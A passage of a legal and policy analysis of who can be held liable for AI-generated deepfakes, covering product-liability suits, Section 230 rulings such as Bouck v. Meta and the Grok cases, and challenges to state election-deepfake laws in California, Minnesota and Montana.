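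The decision is a weak precedent. Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to the National Law Review, and the parties settled before she reached the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still an open question whether the chatbot was a product, and reports that courts have not adopted any general theory of duty or defect for AI.

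Later cases have not resolved much. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI over sexual deepfakes of her, claiming among other things that Grok was defectively designed (MLex, *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). A proposed class action in California makes eleven claims, including product liability, public nuisance and defamation (Tech Policy Press, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*). In September a judge refused to pause that case or move it to Texas, but did not rule on whether Grok is defective (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

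Developers still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In October OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported the company's arguments that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. A ruling in those suits could be more relevant to deepfakes than *Garcia*, because they concern a user who committed a crime against other people.

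Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

### The AI LEAD Act and the EU directive

Congress could apply products liability law to AI systems by passing the bipartisan AI LEAD Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a developer would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous systems. A deployer would share that liability if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit either company's liability.

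Under S. 2937, a deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would give a small app a reason to rent its model from an established company, since otherwise it might face the lawsuit alone. Senators introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. Like the NO FAKES Act, it has until January 2027 to pass.

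The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act also contributed to the damage, an argument that American developers rely on heavily.

But the directive compensates individuals only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Financial loss or an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. A woman who develops depression after strangers circulate a sexual deepfake of her might have a claim. A candidate who loses an election because of a fake speech would not, unless it also made her ill. A voter who stayed home because of the speech would almost certainly recover nothing.

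### Liability at every link

Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, proposed something much broader on behalf of Control AI, an advocacy group. They would make it a crime to create or spread a deepfake, and would hold three kinds of company liable for negligence:

- Developers would have to make their models refuse fraudulent and sexual requests, show that users can't easily defeat the safeguards, and keep illegal material out of the training data.
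- Model providers, which offer models to users, would have to monitor those users and cut off the ones who try to make deepfakes.
- Compute providers, which rent out the computers that train and run models, would have to do the same.

The last two duties resemble the rules that require banks to identify their customers and watch for money laundering. Miotti and Wasil compare developers to the makers of GPS chips, who must ensure that the chips stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them to guide weapons.

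The paper predicts that existing law would impose no consequences for the New Hampshire robocall on anyone except its creator. The FCC's settlement with the phone company Lingo soon showed that this was wrong for phone companies, which the paper leaves out of its account of the supply chain. The paper's proposal would have allowed a suit against ElevenLabs if ElevenLabs had been negligent, but it would not have affected Lingo.

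The case for also holding compute providers responsible for election deepfakes is doubtful. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, but someone can clone a voice on a laptop without renting any. A cloud company trying to catch deceivers would also have to inspect the activity of other customers, many of whom have good reasons for privacy.

On free speech, Miotti and Wasil note that copyright and defamation law restrict speech while leaving room for fair use and parody. But defamation law is an awkward precedent for their proposal. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues over a false statement must prove that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Their proposal would make a developer liable for mere carelessness, so an official could find it easier to sue the developer than the person who made the false statement.

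### Third parties, small developers and open-weight models

A developer will also argue that it did not cause the harm, because a third party decided to deceive people. The analogy of the loaded gun in the playground only partly answers this, because a child who finds a gun is much less responsible than an adult who plans a fraud. Courts sometimes hold a company liable for someone else's deliberate wrong if the risk of that wrong is what made the company's conduct careless. The developer's position is worse if its software contributed to the content. SpaceXSI says it did not determine what users asked Grok for, but Asato says the company admits that it rewrote their requests to add graphic details. A developer would have the same problem if its generator invented false voting instructions in response to a vague request.

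Safeguards are harder for small companies to afford. A $50,000 filter costs 5 cents per request for a company that handles a million requests, but $2.50 for one that handles 20,000, which is more than the $2 a lawful request was worth in the earlier example. Under the risk-utility test, a court might reasonably decide that the small company's product was not defective without the filter. Deceivers could then switch to that company. A shared filter, perhaps supplied by the developer of the underlying model, would reduce the problem.

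Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues have three answers to the objection that anyone can strip the safeguards from openly released software:

- Courts could hold the person who removed the safeguards liable instead of the original developer.
- The developer could satisfy its duty by releasing the software under a license that forbids removing them.
- Removing them takes some expertise, which would deter many users.

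The license is the weakest of these. Someone willing to commit election fraud will not worry about breaching a license, and a developer could meet its duty by adding a paragraph to its license. This would also give developers more reason to release models openly to avoid liability.

Miotti and Wasil avoid this by expecting providers to offer models only through connections the providers can monitor and cut off. This requirement would in effect end the open release of capable image and voice models, including for researchers and for people who don't want to send their recordings to a company. It also would not recall the models people already have, because, as Miotti and Wasil acknowledge, nobody can withdraw software after users download it.

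### Who could sue over an election deepfake

The candidate has the clearest personal injury. She might sue the creator for defamation or the misuse of her likeness, but a design-defect claim against the developer would be harder, because courts usually award damages for emotional harm in product cases only when it follows a physical injury. A court also cannot reliably value a lost election in money. For victims of sexual deepfakes, Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest disgorgement, taking away the developer's wrongful profits. These could be the money it saved by omitting safeguards or, more drastically, everything it earned from the unsafe product. With this remedy, a candidate would not have to prove how many votes she had lost, but she would first have to establish the duty of care that the article doubts.

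A voter would need to show that the deepfake affected her personally, for example by giving her a false polling date that she relied on. Even then, a lost vote is neither a physical injury nor damage to property. The New Hampshire voters had statutes that fixed their damages, but no statute does this for a products liability claim against a developer.

An election office could prove its losses more easily. If a county spent $40,000 on letters and extra phone staff after a fake video announced that polling places had closed, it would have receipts. But tort law generally does not compensate purely financial losses, and courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of public services from a wrongdoer. Chicago faced a similar difficulty when it tried to recover its policing costs from the gun industry.

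State attorneys general are in the best position to sue, because they can use consumer protection laws without finding a voter who can prove a loss. Virginia and Oregon sued Grok's owners on November 23, 2026, alleging that they had misled consumers about its safeguards against sexual images. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each willful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Both also want court orders, which may matter more to a company of that size. The AI LEAD Act would also let state and federal attorneys general sue over defective design, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*.

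Consumer protection suits depend heavily on what the company promised. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits eight other states filed against OpenAI in October also mainly accused it of making unfounded safety claims. A developer that advertises strong protection against election deepfakes but doesn't provide it could face a similar suit, though it could reduce that risk by promising less. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was unlawful whatever the company had promised. If the court agrees, promising less would not be enough to avoid liability.

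## Section 230 cases on where hosting ends and creating begins

An American company sued over a deepfake can usually raise Section 230 before the court considers negligence or defective design. The defense is strong for a platform that only hosted someone else's deepfake and much weaker for the company whose generator produced it, though courts have hardly begun to decide how much weaker.

### The statute and the three-part test

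In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. A service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress responded with Section 230, under which no online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider".

Courts apply a three-part test, which appears in the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026). (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states.) Section 230 bars a claim if:

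- the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, which includes nearly every website and app
- the claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information
- somebody else provided that information

To decide whether a claim treats a company as a publisher, judges ask what legal duty the company allegedly had. If that duty would require the company to monitor its users' posts, Section 230 bars the claim, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

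Whether Section 230 protects a generator's owner depends mainly on who provided the information. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information, so one deepfake can have several providers. A company that made part of a deepfake can't say that it came from "another" provider, even if a user had the idea, wrote the request and posted the result. If Congress had written "mainly responsible", the owner would have a decent defense whenever the user gave detailed instructions.

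The statute also protects users, so someone who reposts another person's deepfake is generally immune from liability for it, but not for anything she adds. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes suits against two Missouri state senators who reposted a false claim that a man photographed in handcuffs was the gunman at the Kansas City Chiefs' Super Bowl parade. A federal court let both suits proceed because the senators had added their own comments.

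### From hosting to recommending

*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) began after an anonymous user posted advertisements on AOL, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number, for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats. He sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly and failing to stop new ones. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the suit even though Zeran had told AOL the posts were fake. It reasoned that if complaints could create liability, a service would have an incentive to remove whatever anybody complained about.

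Under *Zeran*, a platform that leaves up a deepfake someone made elsewhere isn't liable to the candidate, even after she proves it is fake. States can't easily change this, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law. A federal judge struck down California's law on election deepfakes on platforms after a challenge based partly on Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

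Some judges think *Zeran* went too far. Before the internet, a bookseller could be liable for selling a defamatory book if he knew what was in it. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), Judge Ryan Nelson of the Ninth Circuit wrote that Congress had meant to bring this traditional "distributor" immunity online. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, calls that history "a bogus meme that will never die". If Nelson's view prevailed, a platform would have to take candidates' complaints seriously, including false complaints from their opponents.

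A service can lose its Section 230 protection by shaping what users post. Roommates.com, which matched people looking for housing, made its users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the resulting profiles, because it had contributed materially to their alleged illegality. But Section 230 protected the site's blank box for additional comments, since the site didn't tell anyone what to write there. The housing groups that sued eventually lost the case, because the same court held in 2012 that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

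Under *Roommates.com*, a platform that ranks videos by popularity would keep its Section 230 immunity, because the ranking adds nothing to what makes a deepfake unlawful. Its claim to immunity would be weaker if it offered a template for faking an opponent's confession.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Three young men died in a car crash shortly after one of them had used it at 123 miles per hour, and two of the families sued, arguing that the filter encouraged speeding. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because the duty to design a safe product had nothing to do with publishing anyone's message. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway similarly distinguished an app's defects from the ideas expressed in it.

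The speed filter case probably wouldn't help a candidate who objects to a platform's ranking system. The filter was dangerous regardless of what the photo showed, while a ranking system harms the candidate only because of what is in the clip. She would have a better claim if the platform had sold an impostor a badge reading "verified election office", because the platform itself would have supplied the badge.

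The courts disagree most about recommendations. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had just treated a platform's selection of posts as expression that the First Amendment can protect. The judges suggested that the result might have been different if the girl had searched for the video.

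The Ninth Circuit still protects recommendations. In *Dyroff* (2019), it held that features that treat all content alike are only tools for spreading what users say. On November 3, 2026, it applied *Dyroff* to a claim that Instagram's algorithms had connected sex traffickers with vulnerable people, and held that *Moody* had not changed the rule. The decision is unpublished, so it sets no precedent. It also reversed part of the dismissal, which had covered claims about Instagram's design as well. In another case, two women who blame Facebook's algorithms for the destruction of their villages in Myanmar asked the full court for a rehearing, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

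For now, a platform that recommends an election deepfake could face trial in Philadelphia for something that Section 230 protects in Los Angeles.

### Meta's AI advertising tools

On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California issued the most important ruling so far on generative AI, in *Bouck v. Meta*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) recounts that the plaintiffs lost money on a Chinese penny stock, China Liberal Education Holdings. Scammers drew them in with Facebook and Instagram ads that seemed to show well-known people, including Kevin O'Leary of the TV show *Shark Tank*, offering stock tips. Election deepfakes can similarly use a well-known person's likeness to deceive voters.

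Tushnet's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* describes the three Meta tools at issue. One chooses the images and layout that will probably work best for each viewer. Another mixes an advertiser's pictures and text into new combinations. The third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write new text and alter images. The plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used these tools to produce different versions of the same fraudulent advertisement.

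Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything illegal. Seeborg disagreed, holding that Section 230 allows a service to arrange what its users provide but not to create the information itself. He cited a test by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement aimed at people interested in 10% weekly returns. The tool produced one and added lines of its own, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". The journalist hadn't written that line, so Meta was at least partly responsible for it.

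On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar case in the Northern District of California, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Scammers had used the names and faces of real financial advisers, who sued Meta for spreading the advertisements. But they alleged in their complaint that the scammers had made the advertisements and that Meta had only amplified them. Seeborg wrote that this was "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" and held that Section 230 barred most of the claims. He let the advisers amend their complaint. They now say the impersonation happened only in WhatsApp chats, a concession that Meta calls "fatal" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit*).

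The *Bouck* plaintiffs won on Section 230 in March, but Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Seeborg dismissed their case on June 11. The reason was that if Meta had helped write the false statements that led people to buy shares, a federal securities statute barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. The statute covers only securities, so it wouldn't protect a platform whose tools had made a deepfake of a candidate. The March ruling on Section 230 therefore remains useful to future plaintiffs, although a trial court's decision doesn't bind other judges.

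Seeborg also held that a jury could infer that Meta knew about the fraud, because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous" and had passed its review. Meta pointed out that software does the reviewing, but Seeborg did not accept this as an excuse. Tushnet and Goldman both criticize this part of the ruling, and it is hard to see how a program's approval of an advertisement shows that anyone at Meta understood it. The inference would also be less useful in an election case, because a well-made fake clip of a senator giving a speech looks real, whereas an offer of 40% daily returns looks like a fraud to anyone who reads it.

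### Arguments for protecting generators

A developer can argue that its generator produces nothing until a user instructs it. The user chooses the politician, the words and the purpose, and the same software can produce a birthday greeting or a fake confession. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes the argument that such a tool is neutral because it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. The statute's definitions also offer some support, since they include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and "organize, reorganize, or translate" it.

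Creating new content is not on that list, however, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not protect generative AI. A tool's neutrality also doesn't determine who provided the information. Users typed the text in the blank box on Roommates.com, whereas a generator produces the content itself.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argues that whether Section 230 applies depends on how an AI system works. It considers four designs separately: a basic model trained on text from the internet, a system that only quotes existing documents, one that looks up documents before it writes an answer, and a model its developer has adjusted using human feedback.

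The quoting system has the best claim to protection, since other people wrote everything it displays. A basic model, however, can produce statements that nobody made. Henderson and colleagues mention that one version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he has written academic articles about them. It would be hard to name any "provider" of that statement other than OpenAI.

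They oppose blanket immunity, but they also warn against broad liability and want courts to consider what designs a rule will encourage. For example, developers use human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, among other things. If a court treated that training as "development" of whatever the model later produced, a developer would weaken its own Section 230 defense by making its model safer.

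An image or video generator can't rely on the argument for quoting, because it makes a new picture each time. Voice cloning is harder to classify. Kramer wrote every word of the New Hampshire robocall, and ElevenLabs's software supplied only the voice. If the wrong was giving voters false information about voting, the software contributed little more than a word processor would have, but if it was pretending to be Biden, the software produced the voice that made the call deceptive. A court applying *Roommates.com* would probably find a material contribution, since few people would have listened to Kramer reading the script himself. The company's position would be worse if a user had asked only for a recording that would keep Democrats at home and the software had also written the script.

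A developer that only publishes an open-weight model may not be providing an interactive computer service, so Section 230 might not apply. But the developer also didn't generate the deepfake, so a plaintiff would need another reason to hold it responsible.

### The lawsuits over Grok

The suits against xAI could test these arguments more directly, because Grok can both make an image and publish it. The first proposed class action, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), began with a woman who posted a photo of herself, fully clothed, on X on January 2. The next day she found that Grok had changed it to show her in a revealing bikini and had posted the result publicly, according to Tech Policy Press. Even if a user requested the image, the company's system made and posted it.

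Another plaintiff says Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days, KQED reported. A third alleges that her father used Grok to alter childhood pictures of her, which never appeared on X. The law on hosting doesn't apply to her claim, so a court would have to decide whether Section 230 protects generation by itself.

xAI's position is that the user is responsible. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. It also countersued Ashley St. Clair on the day it moved her case to federal court, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

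No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Section 230 protects xAI. The rulings in the first class action have been procedural. In July, the court let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because they reasonably feared retaliation, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September, it refused to pause or move the case. Three plaintiffs, two of them children, filed another suit, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), in March. A later complaint alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it has produced, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Popular AI reported that the claims by Virginia and Oregon were also unresolved on December 2.

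Grok raises another problem during elections, because people on X ask it whether a clip is real. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, points out that X has its best defense when it only hosts a fake that someone made with another company's tool. If Grok says the fake is genuine, X itself has made a new false statement. Villanueva compares this to a Fourth Circuit case in which Section 230 did not bar claims that a company had introduced errors into public records by processing them. He notes that no court has stated a clear rule for a platform that also checks the content it hosts.

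### A defense to liability rather than an immunity from suit

Even a company that Section 230 protects may need years to prove that it is protected. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided an appeal by Meta in litigation that combines thousands of lawsuits over addictive and harmful features of social media. The trial judge had held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, and Meta wanted the appeals court to review that decision immediately.

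A party that loses a ruling ordinarily cannot appeal until the whole case is over. People with immunity from suit, such as many government officials, can appeal sooner because a trial would destroy the right they are claiming. To claim this immunity, Meta relied on a line in Section 230 stating that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the court, read the line as a provision about which laws apply, and held that Section 230 "provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". A company can protect a defense by appealing after the trial. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have squarely decided the question, reached the same conclusion in 2016.

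Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) contends that the statute's main benefit is early dismissal. It quotes the *Roommates.com* opinion, which warned against making websites "face death by ten thousand duck-bites", meaning endless suits they would eventually win. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to…*, adds that Meta can afford long lawsuits but smaller services can't, and expects them to take down users' speech instead. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had supported the plaintiffs, welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

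An invented example shows why the critics are worried. Suppose a disputed post earns a platform $5, and one such post in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit. If judges dismiss such suits early, each costs $50,000 to defend, or 50 cents per disputed post, so the platform leaves the posts up. If the suits go to trial, each costs $1,000,000 to defend, or $10 per disputed post, so the platform would do better to remove all the posts, even if it were certain to win.

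Despite the August ruling, judges can still dismiss cases at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*, and a trial judge can permit an early appeal. The ruling raises costs mainly when a judge rejects the defense or postpones deciding on it. That will probably happen more often in suits over generators than in suits over hosting, since the law on hosting is much more settled.

### One clip, from the request to the advertisement

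Suppose a user asks a platform's own generator for a video of a candidate for governor confessing to a crime. The generator writes the confession and produces her face and voice. The user posts the clip on the platform, and the platform's algorithm recommends it to 300,000 people. A political group then pays to show it as an ad. The candidate sues the platform for defamation in California.

Section 230 probably doesn't protect the platform for generating the clip, since the platform is at least partly responsible for creating it. The platform would have a better argument if the user had uploaded a finished video and the tool had only trimmed it or adjusted the brightness.

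Posting and recommending the clip are probably unprotected too, although platforms usually get protection for both. Protection depends on who created the information, and that doesn't change when the user posts it. The platform could argue that the clip was harmless until the user added "leaked video", a caption that was entirely his own. A court might accept this if the user had asked for an obvious parody and then disguised it. The argument is less convincing if the generator produced a realistic confession.

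The same reasoning applies to the advertisement. It would apply more strongly if the platform's advertising tools had written new lines for the candidate or made extra versions for different audiences, as Meta's tools allegedly did for the scammers.

If the user had instead made the same clip with another company's generator and uploaded it, Section 230 would protect the platform from liability for hosting it and, in California, for recommending it. It would probably also protect the platform for selling the advertisement. In *Zenon v. Google* (2024), a New York court held that Google was immune even though it had accepted money for an allegedly deceptive advertisement and had not tried to remove it. The platform would lose that protection only if its own tools had added something deceptive.

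The candidate might do better with a claim for misuse of her likeness, because Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit limits this exception to federal rights, so it didn't help the advisers in *Suddeth*. The Third Circuit has applied it to a state-law claim by a television presenter whose photo appeared in advertisements without her permission.

A platform that lost the protection of Section 230 could still win the case. The candidate would have to prove knowledge or recklessness, as *Sullivan* requires. If she sued for aiding and abetting instead, *Taamneh* would require more than a general awareness that people misuse the service. She would have better evidence of what the company knew if she had reported the clip and proved where it came from, and the platform had then kept selling advertisements with it.

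### What this encourages integrated companies to do

A company that runs both a generator and a social network therefore has a reason to restrict the generator. It could block depictions of candidates or stop its advertising tools from writing political text. Meta barred political advertisers from using its generative tools in November 2023, more than two years before *Bouck*, so companies may have other reasons for such restrictions.

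There is some evidence that companies change their generators when generating an image can cost them money. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI changed Grok in Minnesota after the state passed its law against tools that make sexualized images, and before a judge refused to block the law in September. A federal appeals court has since put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. This is only one company's response to one law, and the law imposed large fines directly, which is a stronger incentive than the risk that a doubtful defense will fail in a future lawsuit.

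The same company has almost no legal reason to remove a deepfake made with somebody else's generator. Section 230 protects it whether it leaves the deepfake up or removes it in good faith, so its decision will depend mostly on its users, advertisers and reputation. Its terms of service may not oblige it to act either, since Seeborg found that Meta's terms state only an "aim" to protect people from scams.

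Restricting the generator may therefore do little to reduce the number of election deepfakes on the platform. A creator whose request is refused can use another company's tool and upload the result, which leaves the platform at less legal risk than if it had made the clip itself. A satirist can do this too, though she may have to pay for another service. The platform has one more reason to avoid provenance marks, since a court could use them to identify clips that Section 230 doesn't cover.

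## American election deepfake laws tested in court

Section 230 doesn't protect the person who makes a deepfake, and most American election deepfake laws target that person or whoever pays for the deepfake. By mid-2026, 31 states had passed such laws. Courts have examined only a few of them and have mostly ruled against the broad ones on First Amendment grounds.

### What the laws require and of whom

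In 2019, Texas passed one of the first election deepfake laws. The law made it a crime to create a deceptive video and have it published within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or change the result. Many later laws let a campaign use a deepfake if it carries a label.

*Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, is a good guide to how such laws are usually designed. It applies for 90 days before an election to anyone who distributes a deepfake of a candidate or party and knows, or should know, that it is deceptive. The distributor can avoid liability by adding a sentence disclosing that AI generated or manipulated the material. The candidate can ask a court to stop the deepfake, and a first violation usually carries a fine of at most $1,000. The model law exempts satire, news sites that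 tell readers the deepfake is fake, and broadcasters that were paid to air it and had tried in good faith to check it.

The model law places no duty on the company whose generator made the deepfake, and few states impose one. Many states also exempt platforms. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka sees no consensus emerging among the states and no federal rules to fill the gap, so campaigns, their vendors and AI developers have to work out how older laws apply.

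### California's two laws and the Harris video

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labeled it a parody. Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying that it was a parody or made with AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, condemned the video and signed two election deepfake bills on September 17. Kohls sued the same day, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

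The first law, AB 2839, covered people who knowingly distributed deceptive election material. For 120 days before an election, it banned realistic fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Satirists had to add a label in letters as large as the largest text in the video. Kohls's lawyers said a label that size wouldn't fit on his videos. Anyone who received the material could sue, even if it hadn't injured them.

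Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and ruled against all of it on August 29, 2025. He found that it discriminated by viewpoint and that California had turned to censorship before trying fact-checking and replies. He rejected the state's defense of the law as a disclosure rule because a compulsory label would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because California's lawyers couldn't say whether the Harris video violated it. His order protects the people and companies that sued.

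The second law, AB 2655, covered platforms with at least a million users in California. According to *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), these platforms had to give users a way to report election deepfakes, respond within 36 hours, and remove or label any that met the statute's definition. Candidates and officials could ask a court to overrule a platform's decision. Mendez counted at least 866 candidates covered in the 2026 elections, and perhaps several hundred thousand elected officials nationwide.

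He held in August 2025 that Section 230 overrides this law. In his view, California was forcing its "preferred content-moderation scheme" on the platforms under threat of litigation. California's appeal, as X describes it, relies on three arguments:

- The law doesn't treat a platform as a publisher, because it leaves the platform no editorial discretion about what to remove or label.
- Platforms don't have to search for deepfakes themselves.
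- The only duty is to follow the law, which applies to everyone.

X replies that a platform would still have to judge whether each clip met the definition, and that Section 230 prevents a state from taking away the platform's editorial choices. The third argument is the weakest, because if a duty to obey a statute fell outside Section 230, a state could get around it by putting its demand in a statute.

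California appealed on September 19, 2025 (No. 25-6138), and the Ninth Circuit doesn't appear to have ruled yet. In answers filed on March 11, 2026, the challengers defend the ruling on AB 2655, and some also argue that the law would violate the First Amendment even if Section 230 didn't override it.

### Minnesota's law, which no court has upheld or struck down

In 2023, Minnesota made it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake shortly before an election without the consent of the person shown, if the intent is to injure a candidate or influence the result. A first offense can bring 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a second within five years can bring five years in prison, according to FindLaw. Since 2024, a state or local candidate who breaks the law must also give up the nomination or office.

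Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's post of the Harris video. Writing for the Eighth Circuit in *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) ruled against both on February 9 without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

Kohls lacked standing because he couldn't show that the law threatened him. The statute covers only material that a reasonable person would believe, and nobody should believe a video labeled as parody. He argued that the law would discourage others from sharing his work, but he had no evidence of this, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

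Franson did have standing, because she had shared the video without a label. Minnesota argued that no reasonable person would believe the video even unlabeled, but its own expert had testified that viewers often can't tell deepfakes from real recordings, and there was evidence that a governor and a US senator had thought this one realistic. Franson still lost, because she had waited 16 months to ask for an emergency order against a law she had voted for. She can still seek a permanent order. The Eighth Circuit later refused to rehear the case, which is now on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

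The creator of the Harris video labeled it, but the people who shared it didn't, so Minnesota's law exposed the legislator who reposted it to liability and not the creator. That seems a fair way to assign blame for the deception, but it may not hold up in court, because Section 230 also protects users who share other people's material. The Eighth Circuit didn't discuss that question.

On December 2, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino held that X lacked standing to seek a ruling that Section 230 overrides Minnesota's deepfake law. X's filings did not show that it "ever disseminates deepfakes with the specific intent" to injure a candidate or influence an election, and its lawyer conceded the point, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Provinzino did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the law or whether the law violates the First Amendment. X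 has since amended its complaint. In September 2026, Minnesota asked her to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

X had complained that a platform risks criminal penalties for leaving up a doubtful post but faces "no penalty for erring on the side of too much censorship" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk's X lawsuit alleges Minnesota's 'deepfake' ban censors free speech*). X describes the incentive to over-block accurately, but that incentive would apply only if the law covered a platform that doesn't care who wins, and Provinzino's reading suggests that the law doesn't. X's defeat is therefore fairly reassuring for platforms, and it means Minnesota's law gives them little reason to remove anything.

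### Montana and Hawaii

Montana's 2025 deepfake law led to an investigation during the 2026 campaign. A political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out flyers with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the law, and Chris Gallus, the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, wrote to the committee that he was investigating. The committee and its treasurer, the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May.

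Gallus then said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters let the case continue because the plaintiffs could reasonably fear more complaints. On September 16 she stopped the state from enforcing the law against the committee and Bartel, which left them free to run their advertisements in the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, Watters accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored.

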